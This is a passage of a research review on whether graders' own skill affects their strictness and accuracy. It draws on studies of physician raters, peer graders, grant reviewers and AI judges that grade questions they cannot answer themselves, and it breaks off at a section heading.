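Both skilled physicians average one point less than the unskilled one, so both would produce a negative correlation. The researchers had scripted the residents' performances to be unsatisfactory, satisfactory or superior, so comparing the physicians' ratings at each level could show whether skilled physicians grade more harshly or more accurately. The reported correlations don't provide that comparison.

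#### Using oneself as the standard

The same physicians explained their ratings in interviews. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2011), in *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*, analysed about a third of the interviews and found that many physicians compared residents with how they believed they themselves practised. One said of a resident who was breaking bad news, "I would never do that." Another thought an experienced doctor would have asked whether the patient had anything else on their mind. This physician hoped they would have asked too, but wondered whether it was fair to expect the same of someone junior.

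This habit could explain the correlation. A skilled physician who always asks about other worries will notice when a resident doesn't and would give a lower rating, while a physician who never asks may not notice the omission. This resembles a grader using its own answer as the key, and it would also lead physicians to undervalue good practice that differs from their own.

However, the interviews don't show that skilled physicians used themselves as the standard more often, or that doing so lowered their ratings. Physicians also compared residents with others at the same stage, with practising doctors and with what the patient needed, and many switched between standards during a single encounter. Some of their leniency was unrelated to ability. One physician tended to give satisfactory residents a 6 to avoid arguing with them over a 5. Another could distinguish only about four levels of performance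 on the nine-point scale.

*Guidelines* (Kogan, Hatala and colleagues, 2017) recommends choosing observers for their skill at what they will observe, and rates the evidence for this as strong. One reason it gives is that trainees may pick up the deficiencies of a supervisor who treats their own practice as the gold standard. It also describes a study by Holmboe and colleagues in which raters were modestly less lenient and more accurate eight months after eight hours of training in shared standards. This suggests that untrained raters in this field are usually too generous, so a stricter rater is probably more accurate.

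#### Seniority and specialty

Other medical studies compare examiners by seniority, experience or specialty, which are rough substitutes for skill. Most use structured clinical exams, in which candidates move between stations and perform a set task at each. *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias when scoring communication* reports that in Australian exams, junior doctors scored candidates 0.16 points higher than senior doctors did on general communication and 0.18 points higher on clinical communication. The examiners' specialty made no significant difference.

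Specialty seemed to matter in *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty*, where three kinds of examiner scored the communication skills of the same 32 trainees. Specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology gave an average of 49.2, examiners from other fields 53.7, and the people playing the patients 65.2. The scores' reliability across stations was almost the same for all three groups (0.75 to 0.78), so the specialists were stricter but not more consistent. There were only six specialists, so a few harsh individuals could have lowered their average.

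Inexperienced graders can also be harsher. In *Standardized examinees*, inexperienced examiners marked borderline performances significantly lower than experienced examiners did, and their marks were more spread out. This may be because they felt unsure how to classify a poor performance and exaggerated its faults.

Examiners may differ more in severity than in how sharply they separate good work from bad. Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, compared the detailed scores in a large set of exam results with the overall grades for the same performances. Differences in stringency accounted for 34% of the variance in scores, compared with 7% for differences in how much scores rose from one grade to the next. But the grades are also judgements, so an examiner who misjudged a candidate in both the score and the grade would look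 consistent.

### Students grading a grammar test

Kruger and Dunning's grading experiment measured accuracy directly, because each test had a true score. The grades that weak students gave tracked the true scores less closely than the grades that strong students gave. All the graders had taken the same 20-question test four to six weeks earlier, so the researchers knew how well each of them could do it. The weak group had averaged 9.2 right answers and the strong group 16.4.

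The best-known statistical objections to Kruger and Dunning concern the finding that weak students greatly overestimated themselves. Students near the bottom have much more room to overestimate their rank than to underestimate it. An article in Scientific American argues that comparing students' ranks instead of their scores grossly exaggerates the error. Students in the bottom quarter stand at the 12.5th percentile on average, so a student at that average who guesses the 62nd is off by 49.5 percentile points. This objection doesn't affect the grading result, which doesn't depend on how the students ranked themselves.

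Regression to the mean, another common objection, would if anything have made the difference in grading look smaller. Some students were probably in the bottom quarter through bad luck and knew more grammar than their scores suggested, so they would have graded better than truly weak students.

The experiment had only 36 graders, a correlation over five tests is erratic, and the difference between the groups' correlations barely reached statistical significance. The experiment also left out the middle half of the class, so ability probably matters less among typical students than the contrast between the two groups suggests. The weak students may also have taken less care.

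The weak students also made larger errors in total, but Kruger and Dunning ignored the direction of the errors, so the totals don't show which group was harsher. The direction would also have helped test whether students used their own answers as the key. A student with 9 right answers who marked this way could credit at most 9 of a classmate's right answers, plus any mistakes they shared. The average classmate had 13 right answers, so this student would give that classmate too low a score unless the two shared at least four mistakes.

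Weak graders who use themselves as the standard can therefore be harsh on one kind of task and lenient on another. On a multiple-choice test, a grader whose own answers are wrong will reject right ones. A physician watching an interview looks for faults, and will miss some if they have a poor idea of good practice.

Kruger and Dunning expect skill at judging to go with skill at doing only in fields such as grammar and logic, where knowing the rules largely makes a person competent. A basketball coach, by contrast, may understand the game very well without being able to dunk.

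### Experience and accuracy among language examiners

Research on language examiners has mostly compared experienced raters with novices, and native speakers with non-native speakers. *Rating Performance among Raters of Different Experience* (Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore, 2020) reviews these studies and finds that they conflict. Kim (2015) found that novices misunderstood the rating scale and marked erratically, but that raters with a little experience improved a lot over several sessions. Attali (2016) found that inexperienced raters varied more in severity than experienced ones before training, but that the two groups gave similar ratings afterwards. Other researchers found no important differences. Şahan and Razı (2020), for example, reported that raters used similar strategies and attended to the same criteria whatever their experience.

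The evidence on language background is also mixed. Kang, Rubin and Kermad (2019) found that native speakers were usually stricter than non-native speakers, which would fit the medical results if native speakers are more proficient. But first language is a crude measure of proficiency, since many non-native examiners are highly proficient and many native speakers have never studied the grammar they grade. Weilie (2018) compared teachers with non-teachers on an oral storytelling test and found no difference in severity.

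Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore's own experiment is inconclusive. Fifteen experienced and fifteen inexperienced teachers rated ten students' recorded answers. The paper reports a significant difference between the groups, but its *t* statistic of −0.96 with 28 degrees of freedom corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.35, which is far from significant.

#### Severity models and accuracy models

"Rating quality" can mean severity or accuracy, which is part of the difficulty. Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, measured both in the same raters. Nine trained raters and an expert marked 200 people's answers to 15 short questions on a German listening test. Raters marked each answer right or wrong using a list of correct answers.

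Eckes first estimated severity with the Rasch model from the previous section. For the second analysis, Eckes replaced each mark with a 1 if it matched the expert's and a 0 if it didn't, and modelled the log-odds of a match:

ln(*P*(match) / *P*(mismatch)) = *δ* + *σ* + *λ*

In this accuracy model, *δ* is how easy the test-taker's answers are to mark correctly, *σ* is how easy the question is to mark correctly, and *λ* is the rater's accuracy. Unlike the severity model, it requires marks that the researcher is willing to treat as true.

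The two models can produce very different results for the same raters. Rater 3 and Rater 9 had the same estimated severity, 0.19 logits stricter than the expert, and both accepted 54% of answers. Yet Rater 9 was the most accurate of the nine raters and Rater 3 was the least accurate. A rater who wrongly rejects ten answers and wrongly accepts ten others accepts the same number as one who makes no mistakes, so the severity estimate doesn't reflect those errors.

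The accuracy model is also limited, because it scores both false acceptances and false rejections as 0. Comparing acceptance rates helps to distinguish them. The expert accepted 57% of answers and the nine raters accepted about 54% on average, and their marks differed from the expert's in 7.2% of cases. In roughly two-thirds of those disagreements, the rater must therefore have rejected an answer that the expert accepted. These raters erred mostly by being too strict, whereas the raters in Holmboe's study became more accurate as they became less lenient.

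Accuracy in this study means agreement with one person, who had helped write the raters' manual and train the raters. Eckes didn't test the raters' own listening ability, and all nine were experienced teachers or specialists in German, so differences in accuracy may have come from carelessness or from how they interpreted the manual.

A gap in one rater's understanding would probably show up on particular questions. Eckes looked for raters who were unusually strict or lenient on any question and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found one case out of 150. On question 3, Rater 4 accepted 92 answers when the model predicted about 120, while Rater 8 accepted 144 when the model predicted 125. Question 3 was the hardest to mark accurately, so the two raters may have differed in how strictly they judged ambiguous answers. The list of correct answers probably helped keep such cases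 rare.

### Peer graders whose own work has a score

Peer grading gives researchers a measure of the grader's ability, because every grader has also submitted work. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) analysed 63,199 grades from two runs of an online course in human–computer interaction. About 3,600 students in each run submitted at least one assignment, usually a design task for a website. Each student graded five submissions per assignment, and the course gave each submission the median of four classmates' grades.

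Their model contains four quantities:

- *sᵤ* is the true score of submission *u*, which the model has to estimate.
- *bᵥ* is the bias of grader *v*, the number of points by which that grader tends to mark too high (or too low, if it is negative).
- *τᵥ* is the grader's reliability, meaning how closely their grades cluster around the true score once the model has removed their bias. It is the inverse of the variance.
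- *zᵤᵛ* is the grade that grader *v* actually gave to submission *u*.

In the first version of the model, the grade comes from a normal distribution with mean *sᵤ* + *bᵥ* and variance 1/*τᵥ*. Each grader has a separate reliability, which the model must estimate from only four or five grades. The third version ties it to the grader's own score, *sᵥ*:

*zᵤᵛ* ~ Normal(*sᵤ* + *bᵥ*, 1 / (*θ*₁*sᵥ* + *θ*₀))

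The two numbers *θ*₀ and *θ*₁ are the same for everyone. If *θ*₁ is positive, students who score higher are more reliable graders, so their grades count for more. Suppose *θ*₀ is 0.004 and *θ*₁ is 0.0002. A grader who scored 30 has a reliability of 0.01, which means a typical error of 10 points, and one who scored 80 has a reliability of 0.02, which means a typical error of about 7 points. If their grades for a submission are 70 and 82 after correction for bias, the second grade gets twice the weight of the first, and the weighted average is 78, compared with a plain average of 76. The full model also pulls the estimate towards the class average.

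A grader's reliability depends on their own score, and that score depends on the reliability of the classmates who graded them. Piech and colleagues therefore estimated scores and reliabilities together. A side effect is that students who grade carelessly may lower their own marks, because poor grading counts as evidence of weaker work in the model. Piech and colleagues think this could encourage students to grade more carefully.

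#### How much the link helped

To test the models, Piech and colleagues used a few submissions per assignment that had each received about 160 grades. They repeatedly drew four of these grades at random, estimated the score and compared it with the average of all the students' grades. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Method | First course | Second course |
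|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Model with grader bias only | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Bias and a separate reliability for each grader | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Bias and reliability tied to the grader's own score | 5.30 | 4.73 |

Adding the link to the bias-only model reduced the error by 0.12 points in the first course and 0.11 in the second, or about 2%. Piech and colleagues attribute 95% of the total improvement to the bias-only model. Some of that improvement may not come from correcting bias, because the model also uses the overall distribution of scores, which the median does not use.

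Ability may matter more than the small gain suggests. Students had to assess a training submission correctly before they could grade their classmates, which probably kept out some of the worst graders. A model can also learn little about a grader's reliability from four grades. When Piech and colleagues generated artificial grades from their own model, estimating each grader's reliability made a notable difference only if students graded more than ten submissions.

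#### Who was strict and who was reliable

The grades themselves are more clearly related to ability. Bias fell almost steadily as graders' own scores rose, so stronger students were stricter. They were also generally more reliable, although the very best students were less accurate than those who had done very well. Students were least biased when grading work about as good as their own. The best students marked the worst submissions too low, and the worst students marked the best submissions too high.

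This last pattern fits better with students comparing others' work with their own, as the physicians did, than with weak students failing to recognise good work. A good website may impress a poor designer, and a bad one may especially disappoint a good designer. If weak students failed to recognise good work, they would mark the best submissions too low.

However, the "true" scores in this study are the students' consensus. Piech and colleagues chose this over the staff's grades because they thought the two differed mainly where the marking instructions were ambiguous. If most students overlook a fault and the best students notice it, the best students will look too harsh and less accurate. This could explain why reliability dropped among the very best students, and it means the stronger students' strictness may not have been an error.

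Effort may also explain some of the link between skill and grading. Students who graded very quickly were unreliable and slightly generous, and the most consistent graders usually took about 20 minutes. If stronger students also take more care, their grades would be stricter and more reliable even if understanding the subject made no difference.

### Which claim the human evidence favours

For open-ended work, the evidence that skilled people usually grade more harshly is stronger than the evidence that they grade more accurately. Both the physician study and the online student study measured the graders' own performance and found that the better performers were stricter. The contrary results come mainly from studies that compared graders by experience, which doesn't guarantee skill. But stricter grading is more accurate only if other graders are too generous, and neither the physician study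 nor the student study compared its graders with an independent standard.

For questions with known answers, there is stronger evidence that skilled graders are better at telling good answers from bad ones than that they grade more harshly. Kruger and Dunning found that weak students were worse at telling good tests from bad ones. In their logic-puzzle experiment, a short lesson improved students' marking, which is stronger causal evidence than any of the correlations between skill and severity.

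These studies give the least support to the claim that graders use their own answers as the answer key. The physicians described doing something similar, and the online students' grades were consistent with it, but none of the researchers checked whether graders made the same mistakes when grading as in their own work.

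## How reviewers' expertise shapes their scores for research

Funding agencies, journals and conferences ask researchers to judge one another's work, and usually pick reviewers who study similar topics. If reviewers reward answers that resemble their own, they should favour research close to their own. The evidence conflicts. In a randomised experiment, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals near their own field. But at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels were more likely to fund applicants whose work their influential members had cited.

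### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school invited ideas for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as reviewers, some from this field and some from outside it, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. Reviewers worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals, and scored the likely impact of each from 1 to 10. This produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal.

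Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between a reviewer and a proposal using the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 keywords on average, and the researchers counted how many of each reviewer's papers carried each keyword. They treated the two lists as vectors and took the angle between them. Suppose a proposal has the keywords "insulin" and "mice" but not "bone". A reviewer with eight papers on insulin, six on mice and none on bone is 8 degrees away from it. A reviewer with none on insulin, six on mice and eight on bone is 65 degrees away. The researchers converted the angles to percentiles, so distance runs from about 0 for the closest pairs to 1 for the most distant.

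Their main analysis fits this equation:

score = *β* × distance + reviewer effect + proposal effect + error

The reviewer effect absorbs each person's general severity, and the proposal effect absorbs the quality of the proposal. *β* then shows whether the same proposal gets higher scores from distant reviewers than from close ones. The estimate was 0.86 points, with a standard error of 0.33. A reviewer at the 90th percentile of distance would therefore give a proposal about 0.7 points more than a reviewer at the 10th. The relationship was roughly linear and held for almost all reviewers.

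The skilled physicians in the previous section gave lower ratings than their less skilled colleagues. Here, the same reviewer was stricter with work close to their own field than with work further away, so the temperaments of experts and non-experts can't explain the difference in scores. This pattern also counts against the idea that reviewers simply reward familiar work. They might still have judged the work against their own practice, since a reviewer who runs similar experiments will have firm views about how to run them and will notice departures.

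Boudreau and colleagues favour a related explanation, that experts who work close to a proposal's topic notice more about it and that most of what they notice is bad. Anyone can see the appeal of a new diabetes treatment, but it takes knowledge of the field to see that the proposed experiment won't work.

Rivalry could also explain the low scores, since a reviewer may want to hold back an idea that competes with their own, even without knowing whose it is. Boudreau and colleagues argue that rivals would be especially harsh on the proposals closest to their own work, or on those that were both close and novel, but the scores showed neither pattern. This makes rivalry less likely but doesn't exclude it, because competition for money and attention might decline gradually with distance from the reviewer's own work and produce the same straight-line relationship between distance and score.

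None of this shows that the close reviewers were more accurate. If distant reviewers were guessing, their scores might vary more, and Boudreau and colleagues found no such increase. But a reviewer who cannot judge proposals may cautiously give them all a 6, which makes the scores very consistent without separating strong proposals from weak ones.

The researchers also ranked the 150 proposals twice, once by the scores of all their reviewers and once by the scores of those closest in expertise. A proposal's position differed by 32 places on average between the two rankings. Two random orderings would differ by about 50, so the choice of reviewers mattered a great deal, although a ranking based on fewer scores is also noisier. When the researchers removed some of this noise from the expert ranking, it moved further from the other reviewers' ranking, but only among the better proposals. They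 take this as a sign that experts can see fine differences between good proposals. They had no measure of the proposals' later success, so they could not check which ranking was right.

### Novel proposals

Unlike distance, which compares a proposal with one reviewer's work, novelty compares it with the whole medical literature. Boudreau and colleagues listed every pair of a proposal's keywords and calculated the share that had never appeared together in a published paper. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six are new, the share is 9%. They converted these shares to percentiles too.

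The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, length, the author's publication record and several other features. Scores rose with novelty at first and fell only among the most novel fifth of proposals. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts interpret very unusual ideas through what they already know, and so misjudge them.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on distance because a researcher can randomly assign reviewers to proposals but can't randomly assign how novel a proposal is. The estimate uses only the 689 scores for proposals from within the school, and it depends heavily on the adjustments. The unadjusted correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, or about a quarter of a point between the least and most novel proposals. Very novel proposals may also be worse bets on average, in which case the low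 scores would be correct.

If reviewers were defending their own way of working, they might penalize novelty most in their own field. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that the penalty depended on how far the research was from the reviewer's field, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

### Separating knowledge from favouritism

Testing whether reviewers who work in a proposal's area judge it better requires a measure of the proposal's quality. The economist Danielle Li (2017) found such a measure for NIH grants and concluded, in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, that reviewers are both better informed about work in their own area and more biased towards it. A draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the design, which covers almost 100,000 applications.

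Li first needed to measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. The NIH expects so much preliminary evidence for its large grants that many applicants have nearly finished the research when they apply, and often publish it even without the grant. Li matched the words in each application's title to papers that the applicant published around the time of the review, then counted how often other researchers cited those papers. The papers came out too soon for the grant money to have affected them.

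Li then counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists tend to cite good work, so cited applicants may deserve more grants than uncited ones. This makes a direct comparison of the two groups unfair, and citation counts measure quality too roughly to correct for the difference.

Li used the structure of NIH panels to avoid this problem. Permanent members serve four-year terms, while temporary members attend as needed. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Suppose two permanent members have cited one applicant and two temporary members have cited another. The applicants are probably about equally good,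 but the panel members who know the first applicant's work have more influence. As a check, Li also compared the same applicant's results at different meetings.

The last step distinguishes bias from knowledge by looking at weak and strong applications separately. Bias towards related applicants should help all their applications, while better knowledge should help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones. The table illustrates this with invented chances of funding.

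| Influential panel members | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| Have no link to the applicant | 10% | 30% |
| Favour the applicant but know no more | 15% | 35% |
| Know more but don't favour the applicant | 5% | 35% |
| Know more and favour the applicant | 10% | 40% |

In this example, favouritism and knowledge have the same effect on the strong application's score, so only the weak application's score can distinguish them. In the earlier acceptance model, favouritism changes the reviewer's leniency, while knowledge widens the gap in acceptance between good and bad work.

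In Li's draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by an average of 3.1%, as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation would. The gain was concentrated among good applications. When Li measured quality by papers from the year before the review, each additional such member raised the chance of funding by about 1.9 percentage points in the top quarter of applications and made no detectable difference in the bottom quarter. This resembles the last row of the table, where weak applications escape closer scrutiny because of bias.

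Panels' decisions also followed quality more closely when they knew the applicant's work. The draft reports that the correlation between quality and the panel's decision was over 50% higher for applicants with a link to at least one permanent member. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites a later version of Li's study that put the increase at 30%. Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The published abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

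The size of reviewers' bias is harder to establish than their better ability to tell good applications from weak ones. The NIH rejects more than 80% of applicants, and in Li's model a panel that knew nothing about an application's quality would reject it. Better information can therefore raise the average chance of funding even without bias, because panels fund more of the good applications. How much of the 3.1% is favouritism depends on how well the model describes the way panels use their information.

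Reviewers could also appear knowledgeable because they share the tastes of their field. Li measures quality by citations, and the scientists who cite a paper often work in the same area as the reviewers. If people in that area overrate a fashionable method, panel members will fund it and their colleagues will cite it, which will make the panel's judgement look good.

### How closeness can both lower scores and help applicants

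The two studies differ in several ways that might explain their opposite results. Boudreau and colleagues hid the applicants' names and analysed individual scores, while NIH reviewers knew the names and decided as a panel after a discussion. Reviewers might be tough on ideas close to their own expertise but kind to people they know.

Gallo and colleagues analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical funding applications from 2009 to 2012. Two reviewers scored each application without conferring, but they knew who had applied. Each reviewer also rated their own expertise on the subject. Reviewers who rated themselves more expert gave worse scores, with a difference of 0.84 points on a five-point scale between the most and least expert. Knowing who has applied is therefore not enough to make experts score more favourably than less expert reviewers.

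Applicants' reputations may still have had some influence. For established applicants, a one-standard-deviation increase in a reviewer's self-rated expertise was associated with a score 0.24 points worse from junior reviewers but only 0.09 points worse from senior ones. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may give more weight to an applicant's track record, which would soften their criticism of the proposal.

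This study can't separate expertise from general severity as well as the randomised experiment could. Most of its reviewers assessed only one application, so we can't tell whether the same person is milder outside their own subject. People who rate their own expertise highly may also be more confident critics. Expertise explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in scores, and pairs of more expert reviewers disagreed slightly more than other pairs. This doesn't suggest that experts are more accurate, although they could disagree because they notice different faults.

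| Study | Measure of closeness | Applicant's name | Verdict | Result for closer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Shared keywords | Hidden | Individual score | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | Self-rated expertise | Visible | Individual score | Lower scores |
| Li | Reviewer has cited the applicant | Visible | Panel's decision | Higher chance of funding, better discrimination |

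Much of the difference probably comes from how closeness was measured. Two scientists can work on the same disease without using each other's results, and may be competitors. A scientist who cites another's work has at least found it relevant, and may gain if it attracts more money and attention.

Both effects can exist at once. Suppose a reviewer in a distant field would give a proposal a 6. A reviewer on the same topic sees more faults and gives it a 5. A third also works on the topic and builds on the applicant's research. This reviewer sees the same faults but wants the work to continue, and gives it a 6.5. The medical school experiment mostly compares reviewers like the first and second, so closeness appears to lower scores. Each NIH panel covers a particular theme, so most members know the general topic. Li's comparison is therefore more like one between the second and third reviewers,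 and closeness appears to raise scores.

Li's finding about how well reviewers tell good proposals from bad is consistent with the experiment. Reviewers can score proposals close to their own expertise lower and still be better at judging which of them are good. Boudreau and colleagues suspected this but had no measure of quality to test it.

### Closeness, experience and ability

A competence effect depends on whether the grader could do the work, and none of these measures captures that well. The keyword angle reflects the topics of a reviewer's papers, regardless of their number or quality. In the earlier example, someone whose only paper was on insulin in mice would have an angle of zero and count as closer to the proposal than the reviewer with eight papers on insulin and six on mice. A statistician who could do the whole analysis might count as distant.

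The reviewers in the experiment were also all accomplished scientists, with an average of 101 published papers each, about ten times as many as the people they were judging. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about graders who are weaker than those they grade. Li's design tests ability even less, because it relies on permanent and temporary members being similarly qualified. Its better-informed reviewers knew more about the applicant's work but were not necessarily better scientists.

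Gallo and colleagues' scale comes closer, because its second-highest level includes the statement "You could apply the techniques of the proposal with little difficulty." But that level also covers knowing the literature and having contacts in the field, so a reviewer's self-rating may reflect these more than skill. Reviewers claimed this level or the highest one in about 97% of the reviews, which left few who doubted that they could do the work.

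Machine learning conferences use much less experienced reviewers, because the number of papers has grown faster than the supply of experts. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, tested whether carefully chosen novices could do the job. They asked students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, to review unpublished papers. Of the 134 who did, the 52 who wrote the best reviews joined the 3,012 regular reviewers at ICML 2020, a major conference. Only 12% of the novices met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers.

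The novices rated their own expertise lower than the regular reviewers did, at 2.83 out of 4 compared with 2.98, but the two groups gave papers similar scores. The novices' scores averaged 3.34 out of 6 and the regular reviewers' averaged 3.25, a difference chance could easily explain. The senior researchers who oversaw the process rated the novices' reviews higher, at 2.26 out of 3 compared with 2.08, without knowing which reviewers were novices.

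These results don't show that ability is unimportant. The researchers had picked the novices for how well they reviewed, offered them a mentor and given them three papers each, while regular reviewers had more than five on average. The novices' papers also matched their interests better. Their reviews were two-thirds longer, which may have impressed the people rating them. A good review can also contain a wrong verdict, and nobody checked whether the novices' scores predicted which papers would prove valuable.

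The regular reviewers provide a larger comparison. The conference had invited about two-thirds of them, mainly for their experience, and the rest were mostly early-career volunteers. It initially assigned two invited reviewers and one volunteer to each paper, so both groups scored largely the same papers. The volunteers gave slightly higher scores, 3.35 compared with 3.21. This fits the pattern of experts being harsher, but the difference is small, and experience is only a rough guide to research ability.

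Italy's national system for qualifying professors draws the five members of each committee at random from professors who volunteer, so some committees have better-published members than others by chance. Those committees chose candidates who went on to have more citations and better careers. This was partly because evaluators worked harder when they served with more accomplished colleagues. Better-published evaluators also gave more weight to the impact of a candidate's publications than to their number. They may therefore have chosen candidates who were likely to be cited because they valued citations, without understanding the research any better.

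## How well AI judges grade questions they cannot answer

None of the studies of research reviewers could check whether a reviewer was able to do the work under review. Researchers can check this for AI judges by having them answer the questions they will grade. Judges agree less with experts when grading questions that the judges themselves answer incorrectly, but some of their grading errors have other causes.

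### Solving the question or judging how the answer looks

Suppose each question has one right answer, and a judge solves it alone and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches its own. Suppose also that the judge's errors are independent of the candidate's. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy at solving the questions, and let *c* be the probability that a wrong candidate answer matches the judge's answer when the judge is also wrong.

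If the candidate is right, the judge accepts it whenever the judge is also right, which has probability *a*. If the candidate is wrong, the judge accepts it only if the judge is wrong too and has made the same mistake. Therefore:

true acceptance rate = *a*

false acceptance rate = (1 − *a*)*c*

discrimination = *a* − (1 − *a*)*c*

The table gives the results when *c* is 0.2.

| Solve accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
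|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2% | 0.88 |
| 60% | 60% | 8% | 0.52 |
| 30% | 30% | 14% | 0.16 |

As this judge gets weaker, it mostly becomes too strict. Between the first row and the last, its false rejection rate rises by 60 percentage points and its false acceptance rate by only 12. On the questions it answers incorrectly, it accepts none of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance.

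In practice, judges and candidates tend to fail on the same hard questions, so their errors are not independent. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and both the judge and the candidate get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. The judge answers only 60% of all questions correctly, but it accepts 75% of right answers because most of them are to easy questions. It also accepts 12.5% of wrong answers, compared with 8% if the errors were independent.

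A judge that accepts any answer whose reasoning looks sound, without solving the question itself, will accept too many wrong answers. For example, it might accept 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The difference between these rates, called discrimination, is 0.45.

Solving the question first works better than judging by appearance when the judge can answer enough of the questions itself. If judging by appearance gives a discrimination of *D*, the share of questions the judge can answer, *a*, must be greater than (*D* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). With *D* at 0.45 and *c* at 0.2, that threshold is about 54%.

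### Most judges accept too much

Early experiments suggested that judges rely heavily on appearance. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was right. When both were right, the four best judges gave the correct verdict more than 95% of the time. They had the most trouble when both were wrong. When only the weaker of the two models had answered correctly, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Simple features of the writing, such as sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2024) also found that the ability to reject wrong answers fell quickly as judges got weaker.

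Later models showed the same tendency. AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models assess one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that the models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A companion page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, adds that a high Elo rating, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers, did not predict good performance as a judge.

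Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven judges grade answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks, without reference answers. Every judge accepted more answers than were right, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points. The excess was at most 7 points on easy arithmetic problems and 11 to 22 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. A judge that solved each question first and accepted only answers that matched its own would instead accept too few. If it solved 70% of the questions correctly, half the candidate answers were right, and two wrong answers matched 20% of the time (*c* = 0.2), it would accept 38% of answers, 12 points below the share that were right.

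### *No Free Labels*: grading with and without the answer

Over-acceptance alone doesn't show that ignorance is the cause, since a judge might be just as generous on questions it can answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing how each judge graded the questions it got right with how it graded those it got wrong. The April 2026 revision covers 160 business and finance questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under a particular accounting standard. Financial professionals wrote these questions and their reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Another 40 questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, an existing test with reference answers written by GPT-4. The researchers corrected 15 of those 40 answers, which were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

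Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Each response received three human verdicts, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. GPT-4o did best on the finance questions, with 68% right, and Yi 1.5 34B did worst of the five judges, with 36%.

The researchers measured agreement with the human verdicts using Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

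κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows κ when judges marked one response at a time as correct or incorrect.

| Judge | Its own attempt | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
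| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with people on the questions it had got wrong, although Yi's difference was small. An expert reference raised every judge's agreement with people, by far the most on the questions the judge had got wrong. Over all the questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached an agreement of 0.63 with expert references, while the larger GPT-4o reached 0.47 without references.

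κ depends on the share of candidates that are right, so comparisons between the "right" and "wrong" rows need some care. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a κ of 0.85 if half the candidates are right and 0.74 if 90% are. This effect may be why GPT-4o, with an expert's answer to compare against, scored higher on questions it had missed than on those it had solved.

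The researchers also had judges choose between one right and one wrong response. GPT-4o's κ was 0.78 on questions it had solved and 0.30 on those it had missed, which means that, leaving ties aside, it chose the right response about 89% and 65% of the time. Because half the responses were right in both groups, the drop on missed questions is not a side effect of how many were right. With an expert reference, κ rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

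#### Using the judge's own answer

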